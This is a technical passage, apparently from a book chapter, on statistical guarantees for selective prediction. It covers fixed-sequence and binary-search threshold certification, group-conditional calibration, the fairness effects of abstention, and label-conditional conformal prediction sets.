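Fixed-sequence testing can fail at its first step if it starts with the strictest threshold. The strictest thresholds have the lowest error rates but accept the fewest cases, and a threshold that accepts fewer than 59 cases can't pass a test for a 5% error rate at $\delta$ = 5%, even if it makes no errors. The procedure then stops without certifying any threshold. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* rejected the method for this reason. In 15 of its 18 runs, the strictest setting suppressed no alarms, which makes the upper bound on the error rate 100%. An earlier version of the program used fixed-sequence testing and certified none of 45 combinations.

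The proof no longer applies if testing starts from the first threshold that passes, because the labels then determine the starting point. Balaji tried this on language models solving school mathematics problems, with the model's own error rate as the target and $\delta$ = 10%. It raised the mean acceptance rate from 21% under the Bonferroni correction to 43%. In the simulated settings it failed less often than $\delta$ allows, but nothing guarantees this on other data.

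Balaji's valid alternative fixes everything before calibration. It sets the thresholds from scores on the training problems so that they should accept 2% of cases, 4%, and so on. The walk starts at the first threshold expected to accept a chosen multiple of the smallest number of cases that could pass the test. Starting at the minimum gave a lower acceptance rate than the Bonferroni correction, because a single error then fails the first test. A simulation based on the training data therefore picks a multiple between 1 and 4.

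With a target of three quarters of the model's error rate and between 67 and 158 calibration problems, the method issued certificates for 28% of calibration sets, compared with 10% under the Bonferroni correction. The mean acceptance rate rose from 5% to 16%. Testing only the starting threshold gave a mean acceptance rate of 10%, so more than a third of the final rate came from the walk. But 16% is still low, and changing the order of the tests doesn't remove the minimum number of answers.

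An operator who cannot guess a good starting point can use several. With $L$ starting points, each walk runs at level $\delta/L$ and stops at its own first failure. *I-CALM* (2026) uses this version to decide when a language model should abstain. A third option is to learn the order of the tests from separate labelled data, which leaves fewer labels for the tests themselves. MAPIE's *Split Fixed Sequence Testing for Precision Control under Multiple Testing* implements this option in open-source software.

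Brom partly defends taking the loosest threshold that passes. This rule and fixed-sequence testing return different thresholds only if some threshold passes below one that fails. The loosest-threshold rule's failure probability is therefore at most $\delta$ plus the probability that the two rules disagree. An operator can check whether they agree on the calibration set, but not how often they would disagree on other calibration sets. With the looser rule, one model with a 99% accuracy target answered 344 of every 1,000 requests instead of 214, and the failure rate was 3.4% instead of 1.2%.

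### When the error can only fall

*Risk-controlling prediction sets* came before Learn then Test and handles a simpler kind of error. Bates and colleagues assume that the expected loss never rises as the system becomes more cautious. They compute an upper bound on this loss at every setting, then choose the least cautious setting where the bound is below the target and stays below it at all more cautious settings.

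Let $t^*$ be the threshold where the true error crosses the target. If the rule selects a threshold below $t^*$, the upper bound at $t^*$ must have been below the target, even though the true error there equals the target. This happens with probability at most $\delta$. The bound only has to hold at the single unknown point $t^*$, so the operator can consider infinitely many thresholds without correcting for multiple tests.

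The error per case meets the assumption. In the table, its upper bound is 4.8% at threshold 0.70 and lower at every stricter threshold, so the rule selects 0.70 from the five listed thresholds.

The theorem does not cover the error per answer, because that error can rise with the threshold. A rule that requires every stricter threshold to pass would also never select one, because the upper bound on the error per answer is 100% at any threshold so high that the system answers no calibration cases. Fixed-sequence testing applies the same rule only to a finite list of thresholds, and the operator chooses the list and a sensible first threshold.

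The requirement that all stricter thresholds pass is necessary even when the error is monotone. In the example with four thresholds, the error is the same at every threshold and therefore monotone, but choosing the loosest passing threshold without this requirement still produced false certificates 10.6% of the time.

### Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search

The best-known algorithm for certifying a selective classifier is older than both methods. Geifman and El-Yaniv published it in 2017 under the name "selection with guaranteed risk". It sorts the $n$ calibration cases by score and looks for a threshold by repeated halving:

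1. Set the threshold at the score in the middle of the remaining range.
2. Compute the exact binomial bound on the error per answer, with failure probability $\delta/k$, where $k = \lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ is the number of steps.
3. If the bound is below the target, continue in the half with looser thresholds; otherwise, continue in the half with stricter ones.
4. After $k$ steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

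With 2,000 cases, the search has 11 steps, each with a failure probability of 0.45%. If the errors are evenly spread between the thresholds listed in the table, the search ends at a threshold near 0.80, with about 1,400 answers.

The search had 13 steps in the CIFAR-10 test, where the system answered about 78% of the images with a 1% error target and $\delta$ = 0.1%. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tested CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet, where they counted an answer as right if the true label was among the network's top five guesses. With a 2% target on ImageNet, one network answered 59% of the test images and got 1.9% of those wrong. The test error was below the target in all 38 results they report, although many of these share the same images.

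*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the algorithm to a program that identifies molecules from mass spectra, and also divides $\delta$ by the number of search steps. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates the guarantee as a theorem that the returned threshold meets the target, whereas the original theorem is about the reported bounds. The last threshold the search tries may fail its test, meaning its bound is above the target, so an implementation should return the loosest threshold that passed.

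### A gap in the proof

At each step of the search, the 2017 proof fixes the number of answers and applies the binomial bound, which fails with probability at most $\delta/k$. Over all $k$ steps, these failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. The argument would be correct if the threshold at each step did not depend on the labels.

After the first step, the choice of threshold depends on the errors observed so far. The second threshold accepts either a quarter or three quarters of the cases, depending on whether the first threshold had few enough errors to pass. The third threshold is one of four possibilities, and the thirteenth is one of up to 4,096. Once we know which route the search took, we also know something about the errors, so their number no longer has the binomial distribution used in the proof.

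The proof gives each step a single chance to fail, but every threshold the search might reach has its own. With 5,000 calibration cases, a union bound over all of them at the level the algorithm uses gives only

$$5{,}000 \times \frac{0.001}{13} \approx 38\%,$$

instead of the stated 0.1%. The true failure probability is surely far lower, because the accepted sets overlap heavily. In Brom's experiments, with $\delta$ = 5%, the algorithm failed in at most 0.4% of calibration samples. So the gap concerns what the proof establishes, and there is no sign that it has harmed anyone's results. There seems to be no published analysis of it. The closest remark is in He, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CascadeFilter*, who warn that an error that falls steadily with the threshold does not by itself justify a binary search with repeated tests.

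A direct fix is to divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds the search could reach, which can be as large as the number of calibration cases. The bound rises slowly as this number grows. For the roughly 31 errors in 3,900 answers on CIFAR-10, the exact bound is about 1.5% with $\delta$ divided by 13 and about 1.8% with $\delta$ divided by 5,000.

Another repair keeps the original division by $k$, but assumes that the operator fixes the list of thresholds in advance and that the true error per answer never falls as the threshold is lowered. If every test gave the correct result, the search would move to a looser threshold after a good one and a stricter threshold after a bad one. It would follow a fixed route of $k$ thresholds that does not depend on the calibration data. The real search leaves this route only when a test gives the wrong result. If a good threshold fails, the search moves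 to stricter thresholds, which are all good, so it can't certify a bad one. It can therefore certify a bad threshold only if a bad threshold on the fixed route passes, and each one passes with probability at most $\delta/k$. The chance of certifying a bad threshold is at most $k \times \delta/k = \delta$.

Fixed-sequence testing needs neither the division nor the second assumption, and it usually lets the model answer more requests. One of Brom's models, with a 99% target, answered 338 of every 1,000 requests with fixed-sequence testing and 156 with the binary search. Another model, with a 95% target, answered more with the binary search, 694 compared with 471. A binary search begins in the middle of the ranking, so a few errors among the highest scores cannot stop it at the start.

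### Thresholds taken from the calibration scores

Geifman and El-Yaniv use calibration scores as thresholds, whereas Learn then Test requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance. Using calibration scores this way is harmless in some procedures but not in others.

Balaji proves that the exact bound is valid when the threshold is the $r$-th highest calibration score, provided that the rank $r$ is fixed in advance, the cases are independent draws and the scores have no ties. If the $r$-th highest score is $t$, the $r-1$ cases above it are independent draws from the part of the population that scores above $t$, because we learn from the $r$-th score only that these cases exceeded it. The number of errors among them is therefore binomial with error rate $R(t)$, as the exact bound requires.

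For example, the operator of the system in the table could decide in advance to answer every case that scores higher than the calibration case ranked 1,401st by score. The test then uses the 1,400 calibration cases ranked above it, as if the threshold had been known beforehand.

The count must exclude the case at the threshold, because the error rate at a score of exactly $t$ may differ from the average above it. Including the case does no harm if cases at the threshold are at least as likely to be wrong as those above it. Otherwise, including it can make the test slightly too lenient, by at most the effect of one observation.

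This result covers each rank separately, so the operator can use a union bound and test $N$ ranks fixed in advance at level $\delta/N$ each. Setting $N = n$ also covers every threshold a binary search could reach, so the first repair of the 2017 algorithm is valid when the thresholds are calibration scores.

It doesn't extend to fixed-sequence testing, whose proof relies on identifying the first bad threshold in the list before seeing the data. If the thresholds are calibration scores, the 1,000th highest score may be a good threshold in one calibration set and a bad one in another, so the rank of the first bad threshold is random. The scores that determine this rank also carry information about the cases above it, so the binomial distribution may not hold for those cases. Balaji avoids the problem by taking the thresholds from training scores. Brom uses the calibration scores, as is common,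 and describes the guarantee as approximate. Learn then Test still failed in at most 3.2% of his samples with $\delta$ = 5%.

### Requiring a minimum acceptance rate

A system can have a valid certificate for its error per answer and still decline almost every case, so an operator may also want a guarantee that it answers at least, say, 40% of cases.

Learn then Test can handle both requirements. The null hypothesis for each threshold becomes "the error is too high or the acceptance rate is too low". The operator computes a p-value for each part and uses the larger one, so a threshold passes only if both p-values are small enough. No correction is needed for the number of requirements, because a threshold that violates one of them can pass only if the test of that requirement makes an error. In the table, threshold 0.80 passes with the Bonferroni correction for five thresholds. Its p-value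 for the error is 0.43%, and with 1,400 answers in 2,000 cases, its p-value for an acceptance rate below 40% is practically zero. Fixed-sequence testing from the strictest threshold would stop immediately, since 0.95 accepts only 30% of cases, so with a minimum acceptance rate the sequence has to start at a lower threshold.

Showing that no threshold can meet both requirements is easier than finding one that does. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a test for this that needs no correction for the number of thresholds the operator considers. The test rules out a threshold if an upper bound on its acceptance rate is too low or a lower bound on its error is too high. If some threshold meets both requirements, the test can rule out every threshold only if the bounds for that one fail, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

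Suppose the operator of the system in the table wants to answer 95% of cases with at most 5% errors. Using bounds that each have a 2.5% probability of failure, the operator finds that the acceptance rate at threshold 0.70 is below 87%, and stricter thresholds accept even fewer cases. At threshold 0, the error rate is at least 6.8%. The operator can conclude with 95% confidence that none of the five thresholds meets both targets, and that the model or the score has to improve.

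### A joint certificate and its cost

Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, add a third quantity, the expected utility of the whole service. Each answer has a value $v$ and each abstention a cost $c$, so with $A$ equal to 1 for an answer and 0 for an abstention, the utility is

$$U = E\big[A\,v - c\,(1-A)\big].$$

The losses can vary in size, and the system may have two parameters, one for its output and one for abstention. The operator trains the model on one dataset, fixes a list of $m$ settings on a second, and uses a third only for certification. For each setting, the procedure computes an upper bound on the average linear loss and lower bounds on the acceptance rate and the utility. A setting qualifies if its loss bound is at most zero and its acceptance bound is at least the required minimum $\pi_{\min}$. The procedure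 picks the qualifying setting with the highest utility bound, or reports that none qualifies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all three bounds hold for the selected setting.

The bound on the linear loss adapts to the loss's observed variance, which helps most when the system seldom answers. Every declined case has a linear loss of zero, so the variance shrinks with the acceptance rate. Dividing the margin on the linear loss by the acceptance rate gives the margin on the error per answer. After this division, a margin that ignores the variance grows in proportion to $1/\pi_{\min}$, while the main term of the adaptive margin grows only as $1/\sqrt{\pi_{\min}}$. At an acceptance rate of 1%, these factors are 100 and 10.

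The theorem requires at least

$$n \ge \frac{32 \ln(32m/\delta)}{\pi_{\min}}$$

certification cases. For the five thresholds in the table, $\delta$ = 5% and a minimum acceptance rate of 40%, that is 646 cases, so 2,000 would seem to be plenty. But meeting this condition does not mean that any threshold will qualify.

| Threshold | Average linear loss | Safety margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
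| 0.95 | −0.0120 | 0.0156 | 0.0036 |
| 0.90 | −0.0150 | 0.0196 | 0.0046 |
| 0.80 | −0.0105 | 0.0246 | 0.0141 |

All the upper bounds are above zero, with the highest at the two looser thresholds, so the procedure certifies nothing. With the same proportions of answers and errors, threshold 0.90 would need about 2,900 cases to qualify and 0.80 about 7,200. The exact binomial tests certify both the error and the acceptance rate at 0.80 with the 2,000 cases available. For right-or-wrong losses, an operator who doesn't need the bound on utility is better off using the binomial tests.

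Yu and Liu's own experiments used much more data, with 33,000 images and 35 settings on ImageNet. When the task was to label every pixel of a photograph, their certificate covered acceptance rates up to 22 percentage points higher than a method based on Hoeffding's inequality. On another image collection, where the loss recorded only whether a prediction was right or wrong, the Hoeffding method did better.

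They also prove that the selected setting has nearly the highest utility among all settings that meet the requirements with room to spare. Those settings must accept at least $2\pi_{\min}$ of cases, and their true error must be below the target by a margin of

$$\gamma_r = 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(64m/\delta)}{n\,\pi_{\min}}} + \frac{14}{3}\cdot\frac{\ln(64m/\delta)}{(n-1)\,\pi_{\min}}$$

for losses between 0 and 1. If $\gamma_r$ exceeds the target, no setting can satisfy this condition and the comparison is empty, as Yu and Liu acknowledge it is at their main operating points. In the example with five thresholds and a 40% minimum, bringing $\gamma_r$ below 5% would take about 144,000 labelled cases.

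## Guarantees for separate groups

At threshold 0.80 in the table of 2,000 cases, the system makes 49 errors in 1,400 answers and passes the test for a 5% target. Twelve of those errors are among the 100 answers it gives to group B. If group B's true error rate were 5%, 100 answers would contain 12 or more errors only about 0.4% of the time. The overall certificate is valid, but the error rate for the small clinic's patients is almost certainly above the target.

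An overall bound barely restricts a group that receives few of the answers. If a share $w$ of the answers goes to group B, then

$$R = (1-w)\,R_A + w\,R_B,$$

so $R \le \alpha$ guarantees only that $R_B \le \alpha/w$. At threshold 0.80, $w$ is 7.1% and the limit for group B is 70%. The system could get 70 of the clinic's 100 answers wrong and still meet the target if it made no errors for the hospital.

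The overall error also depends on the mix of groups. If the error rate is 2.8% for group A and 12% for group B, the overall error reaches 5% once group B accounts for about 24% of the answers. That would happen if the clinic's share of cases rose from 10% to about 31%, with no change within either group.

### How abstention can widen a gap

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.80 reduces the error per answer from 6.7% to 2.8% in group A and from 20% to 12% in group B. The proportional reduction is larger in group A.

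In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern, and worse ones, in five datasets. Each dataset has an attribute that usually accompanies the correct label but can mislead the model. They formed a group for every combination of label and attribute, trained standard models, and tracked the group with the lowest initial accuracy as they raised the threshold.

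| Dataset | Cases | Task | Misleading attribute | Worst group's accuracy as the system answers less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs | Hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 photographs | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | 156,848 chest X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Support device, such as a chest drain | Mixed |
| CivilComments | 448,000 texts | Toxicity | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
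| MultiNLI | 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence implies the other | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, cutting the acceptance rate from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst. In the three mixed cases, according to the researchers' account for the Stanford AI Lab, the worst group gained at most 10 points before the system answered so few cases that the estimates became noisy. On the X-rays, the worst group was patients who had fluid around the lung but no drain yet. The model missed these patients, the ones a doctor most needs to find, because it had learned to look for the drain.

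Jones and colleagues tested whether groups that start with more errors gain more from abstention, since they have more errors to remove. They compared each system with a hypothetical one that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, without regard to group. In their experiments, the real systems did much worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst groups. We can make the same comparison for threshold 0.80 in our table, where the system keeps 73% of all its right answers and 31% of its errors. At those rates, group B would have about 117 right answers and 12 errors, an error rate of 9.4%. It actually has 88 right answers and 12 errors, an error rate of 12%. The score removes about the same share of errors from group B as it does overall, but it discards a much larger share of the group's right answers.

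Jones and colleagues explain this through the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. They scale confidence so that a coin-flip guess has confidence zero. At threshold $t$, the system abstains on margins between $-t$ and $t$, so the accuracy of its answers is

$$\frac{P(M \ge t)}{P(M \ge t) + P(M \le -t)}.$$

They prove a result for symmetric margin distributions that meet a mild condition on their shape, as normal distributions do. As the threshold rises, accuracy on the cases the model answers never falls if accuracy without abstention is at least 50%, and never rises if it is below 50%. The table applies this result to three invented groups whose margins follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

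| Mean margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Acceptance rate at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The second group's error rate starts at 2.5 times the first group's and ends at about seven times. The third group resembles the worst group on CelebA, a group on which the model was wrong more than half the time and raising the threshold made its answers worse.

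The same approach gives a condition for a group to do better than under random selection. Raising the threshold first removes answers with margins near zero, about half of which are wrong. If the worst group has four times the error rate of the others, it needs at least four times their density of answers with margins near zero. Otherwise, removing these answers first helps the other groups more. In the experiments, the worst groups made too many of their errors at high confidence rather than near zero margin.

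Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which models were already known to rely on misleading attributes, so their results don't show how often abstention widens gaps on other datasets. The results do suggest reducing the accuracy gaps between groups before letting the model abstain. Training on the worst group's loss instead of the average brought the groups' accuracies much closer together. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy at a similar rate in every group, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. This method requires group labels for the training data.

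### Calibrating each group on its own

An operator who cannot retrain the model can still give each group its own threshold, provided the groups are disjoint and each case's group is known at decision time. The operator splits the calibration set by group and runs one of the earlier procedures on each part. For prediction sets, this is Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003. The proofs carry over because a group's calibration cases and its next case are exchangeable. If the draws are independent, the cases in each group are independent draws from that group's distribution.

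The average rule for the error per case compares $(1 + \text{errors})/(n+1)$ with the target. On the pooled data it selects threshold 0.70, where the system gives wrong answers to 24 of the clinic's 200 patients, or 12%. On the clinic's cases alone, 0.80 fails, since 13/201 is 6.5%, and 0.90 passes, since 5/201 is 2.5%. The system then answers 60 of the 200 cases instead of 150. Four of those 60 answers are wrong, or 6.7%, so the error per answer still differs from the error per case after group calibration.

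*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) reports on models that predict whether a person has ever had a heart attack, using the answers of 442,067 people to a US health survey. With a coverage target of 90% and one threshold for everyone, the prediction sets covered 99% of people aged 18 to 39 but only 82% of those over 60. In the older group, 59% of the sets contained both labels, which left the decision to a clinician, and 44% of the sets with a single label were wrong.

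Calibrating separately by sex and age brought every group to 90% coverage, but the share of over-60s passed to a clinician rose from 59% to 71%. Since 10% of their prediction sets still miss the true label and only 29% contain a single label, about 35% of the single-label answers must still be wrong. The models were right about nearly all young people, so calibration could only bring their coverage down to 90% by outputting sets with no label for 9.5% of them. Bin Tareaf and colleagues got better results by keeping the common threshold for young people and using separate thresholds for everyone else, which is allowed because a group's error rate can be below the 10% limit.

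### Each group and all groups at once

For certificates, the operator also has to decide whether the failure probability applies to each group separately or to all groups together. If each of $K$ groups gets its own certificate with failure probability $\delta$, each certificate is true with probability at least $1-\delta$. But the chance that at least one is false can be as high as $1-(1-\delta)^K$ when the groups' calibration data are independent. At $\delta$ = 5%, that is 9.75% for two groups and 40% for ten. To guarantee that all the certificates are true with probability at least $1-\delta$, the operator can divide $\delta$ by the number of groups. Average guarantees need no such division, because they involve no failure probability and can all hold together.

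A system with one threshold for everyone also needs no division if it uses only a threshold at which every group passes. The groups' targets are then several requirements on a single threshold, like the error target and the minimum acceptance rate in the previous section. But one group with too little data can stop the system from answering anyone.

In the table below, the operator uses a separate threshold for each group and splits $\delta$ equally between the two groups, so each group's tests run at the 2.5% level. The results come from fixed-sequence testing within each group.

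| Group | Threshold | Errors / answers | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 5 / 560, 16 / 940, 37 / 1,300 | each below 0.1% | pass |
| A | 0.70 | 56 / 1,550 | 0.5% | pass |
| A | 0 | 120 / 1,800 | above 99% | fail, stop |
| B | 0.95 | 1 / 40 | 40% | fail, stop |

Group A gets a certificate at a threshold of 0.70, which is looser than the overall certificate's threshold, but group B gets no certificate. At a level of 2.5%, a test needs at least 72 answers to pass, even if none is wrong. Group B has 40 answers at its strictest threshold, one of them wrong, and its looser thresholds have more answers but far too many errors. Giving group B the whole 5% would not help, since the test would still need at least 59 answers, all of them correct.

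The system now answers 1,550 of the 2,000 cases, or 77.5%, but none from group B. Under the single certificate at 0.80, it answered 70%, including 100 cases from the clinic. An operator who looked only at the total would see an improvement.

More data from the clinic (group B) might change this. If its acceptance and error rates at threshold 0.95 stayed the same, about 1,600 labelled cases instead of 200 would yield 320 answers with eight errors, which would pass. The system would then answer one in five of the clinic's cases.

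### Falling back on a larger group

When a group is too small to certify, an operator may want to rely on a larger group that contains it. Salem, Pontes and colleagues arrange groups in a tree for this purpose in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026). The root contains all cases, its branches are subject areas, and each subject divides into easy, medium and hard questions. Each node gets its own threshold if it passes an exact binomial test at level $\delta$ divided by the number of nodes. A question goes first to its most specific group. If that group has no certified threshold, or the model's confidence is below it, the question moves up to the next larger group. The system abstains if the question also fails at the root.

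Questions that move up are harder than the larger group's average, because the easy ones were already answered in the smaller groups. The method therefore calibrates each node only on the cases that reach it. In our table, the root passes at 0.80 on all 2,000 cases, so a simple fallback would answer 100 of the clinic's cases with a 12% error rate. Under this method, once group A is certified at 0.70, the only cases left above 0.70 come from group B, and the root fails on them too.

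The protection is weaker with many small groups because the theorem bounds the error among the cases that reach each node, not the error within each group. Suppose ten groups have 50 answers each, with six errors in the tenth group and none in the others. No group has enough answers for a certificate at a 5% target. Together they have six errors in 500 answers and pass easily at the root, so the tenth group gets answers with a 12% error rate.

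Salem and colleagues tested three small language models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. They split the questions in half for calibration and testing 500 times, with a target error of 10% and $\delta$ = 5%. In their main demonstration, the calibration data had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, while half of the test questions were hard. A single threshold exceeded 10% test error in 47% of the trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, the figures were 0%, 0% and 11%.

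If valid certificates keep every group's error rate below the target, the overall error rate also stays below it, however the mix of groups changes. However, the three difficulty levels came from the same confidence score that the threshold uses, so more hard questions meant more low-confidence questions by definition. Salem and colleagues therefore repeated the test using a different model's score to set the difficulty levels. The single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of the trials, while the separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

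The full hierarchy costs many answers even when the mix does not change:

| Model | Acceptance rate, single threshold | Acceptance rate, hierarchy | Test error, single threshold | Test error, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The drop is steep because the easy questions can no longer offset the errors on harder ones. Salem and colleagues also compared the hierarchy with a single threshold, set so that both systems answered exactly the same number of questions. They measured how often the worst group's test error exceeded 10%. When the mix of questions was unchanged, the two systems were almost identical, exceeding 10% in 1% to 2.4% of trials, so most of the protection came from answering fewer questions. The hierarchy's advantage is that it finds a suitable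 acceptance rate from the calibration data, whereas the single threshold was set using the hierarchy's rate. On a harder set of questions, two of the three models had error rates above 56% and abstained on every question.

The paper mislabels its single-threshold rule as conformal risk control. It describes the rule as an exact binomial bound on the error per answer that holds with probability $1-\delta$, whereas conformal risk control bounds the average error per case and has no failure probability. The 47% failure rate is therefore for a binomial rule like Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

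The second problem is that each node chooses the loosest passing threshold from 100 candidates, which gives bad thresholds repeated chances to pass, as the previous section explained. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of nodes accounts for the number of groups but not for this search. The proof also wrongly asserts that a finer grid can only make the chosen threshold stricter, when adding candidates can only leave it unchanged or make it looser. Fixed-sequence testing at each node, with thresholds fixed in advance, would correct for the search without dividing $\delta$ further.

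Neither point explains why the single threshold exceeded 10% test error in 9% to 11% of trials when the mix had not changed. Salem and colleagues attribute this to a loose bound on a small calibration set, but a loose bound would make failures rarer. A more likely cause is that they count failures by observed test error, which varies by more than a percentage point around the true error with about 500 test answers. The calibration and test halves also come from the same pool, so a calibration half with unusually few errors leaves unusually many for the test half.

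### Equal error and equal service

Salem and colleagues measure success by the worst group's error on its answered questions. As they warn, a group with no answers therefore cannot count against the system. By this measure, the two-group system in our table is a complete success, although it answers 86% of the hospital's cases and none of the clinic's.

Some inequality in service is unavoidable if both groups are to have the same low error. The minimum abstention rate from an earlier section applies within each group. Reducing group B's error from 20% to 5% requires abstaining on at least $0.15/0.95$, or 15.8%, of its cases, even if the score perfectly separates mistakes from correct answers. For group A, the minimum is 1.8%. An operator who wants equal acceptance rates has to tolerate more errors in group B, withhold correct answers from group A, or improve the model for group B.

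Whether a lower acceptance rate harms a group depends on what happens to the declined cases. Group B may be better off than group A if a specialist sees its declined cases promptly, but it is probably worse off if they join a queue. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines this under British equality law, using hypothetical systems for consumer credit and for predicting reoffending. Loan applicants from groups with sparse credit records would get uncertain predictions more often, and so would more often be sent to manual review, which is slower and less consistent. The threshold is the same for everyone, but under the Equality Act 2010 a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

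They argue that showing the official the uncertain prediction with a warning would be legally safer. They admit that this may not improve decisions, since research found that most of lenders' overrides were no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged. They also list group-specific thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives because, they say, these do not divert people into a separate process. This is doubtful for a system that abstains, since group-specific thresholds divert every patient of the clinic in our table.

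Unequal abstention can also come from the mix of cases within each group. Suppose a system answers 90% of routine cases and 50% of complex ones in both groups. If 80% of group A's cases are routine and only 20% of group B's, the acceptance rates are 82% and 58%, although the system treats similar cases alike. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports abstention rates for a system that predicts how pupils will answer mathematics questions. With 20% abstention overall, the rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender were all between 19% and 22%. The rates by school year were 15% to 18% in years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% in years 9 to 11, and the paper attributes this difference to harder questions. That is plausible, but a model can also abstain more often on a group's cases because its training data included few of them, and abstention rates alone cannot show which cause is responsible.

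### When people use the output

The strongest evidence against equalising a statistical guarantee comes from experiments with prediction sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people for three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming it from a short biography, and recognising the emotion in a voice. For each task, 50 people worked without help and three other groups of 50 saw prediction sets. One group's sets were built with a single threshold for everyone, another's with a separate threshold for each age group or gender, and the third's with a method that fixes the average number of labels. All three methods aimed at 90% coverage. Each person gave 50 answers.

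To measure the benefit for each demographic group, the researchers divided the odds of a right answer with the sets by the odds without them, after adjusting for difficulty. The disparity is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest, so 1 means all groups benefited equally. Each cell gives the largest gap between groups in average set size, followed by the disparity.

| Task | One threshold | Threshold for each group | Fixed average size |
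|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 0.75 / 1.26 | 3.16 / 1.51 | 1.10 / 1.11 |
| Biographies, by gender | 0.03 / 1.12 | 0.43 / 1.33 | 0.01 / 1.34 |
| Voices, by gender | 0.07 / 1.01 | 0.71 / 1.28 | 0.12 / 1.02 |

Calibrating by group made coverage more equal in every task, but it made the benefits less equal. Cresswell and colleagues predicted this before collecting the data. To raise coverage for a group on which the model does poorly, the method has to add labels to that group's sets, and a long list of candidates helps people less than a short one. In the photograph task, people appeared to be slightly less accurate for the older age group with sets calibrated by group than with no help, though the difference was not statistically significant.

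The researchers recommend equalising set sizes instead, but their data support this less firmly than their objection to equal coverage. On the biographies, the fixed-size method produced sets of almost equal size but the largest disparity of the three methods. On the photographs, it had a wider gap in set size than the single threshold but a smaller disparity.

The replies so far come from teams that each include two of the original authors. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human participants with language models and compared five calibration methods on the same three tasks and a fourth, predicting income. In all four tasks, methods with more equal coverage tended to have larger disparities, and methods with more equal set sizes tended to have smaller ones. Each trend rests on only five methods, and the language models reproduced the human results only roughly.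 On the voice task, the disparities for people were 1% with one threshold and 28% with group thresholds, compared with 11% and 79% for the language model. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still requires equal coverage, but adjusts the scores to reduce the differences that remain, for example between women and men in the same occupation.

Selective prediction raises the same conflict in a simpler form. Each answer corresponds to a prediction set with one label, and Cresswell and colleagues found that groups that received more single-label sets tended to improve more in accuracy. If that carries over, giving every group the same error rate on answered cases would most help the groups for which the model was already good, because they would receive most of the answers.

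### Groups defined by the true label

Sometimes the group that needs protection is defined by the answer the system must predict. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy has a 2% error rate. With enough data, it passes any test for a 5% target, even though it misses every ill patient. The operator knows who is ill in the calibration set, but the system cannot apply a special threshold to new patients who are ill, because their diagnosis is not yet known. The same problem arises for the groups in Jones and colleagues' study, such as patients with fluid around the lung but no drain.

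One solution is a single threshold that passes a separate test for each true label. As with other groups that share a threshold, $\delta$ does not have to be divided among the tests. However, the tests can require many labelled cases when a label is rare. To certify an error rate of at most 5% among the ill patients who receive an answer, at $\delta$ = 5%, the operator needs correct answers for at least 59 ill patients, with no errors. At a prevalence of 2%, that takes about 2,950 labelled cases, even if the system answers all of them.

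Prediction sets allow a different threshold for each label. Let $r(x,y)$ measure how badly label $y$ fits case $x$, and let $n_y$ be the number of calibration cases whose true label is $y$. The system computes

$$p_y(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : Y_i = y \text{ and } r(X_i,y) \ge r(x,y)\}}{n_y + 1}$$

for every candidate label and keeps the labels with $p_y(x) > \alpha$. It never needs the true label of the new case, because it compares each candidate only with the calibration cases that really have that label. If the patient is ill, then the patient is exchangeable with the ill calibration cases, so the set omits "ill" with probability at most $\alpha$. The same holds for healthy patients. With a 5% target and fewer than 19 ill calibration cases, $p_{\text{ill}}$ can never fall to 5%, so "ill" stays in every set and the system never tells anyone they are healthy.

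*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that answers if such a set contains exactly one label and refers the case to a person if it contains both labels or neither. The paper interprets an empty set as a sign of an unusual case, but an ordinary case may also produce one, as with the survey respondents under 40.

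This rule limits the error per case among patients with a given true label, not the error per answer. Here is an invented example with 10,000 patients and a 5% target for both labels:

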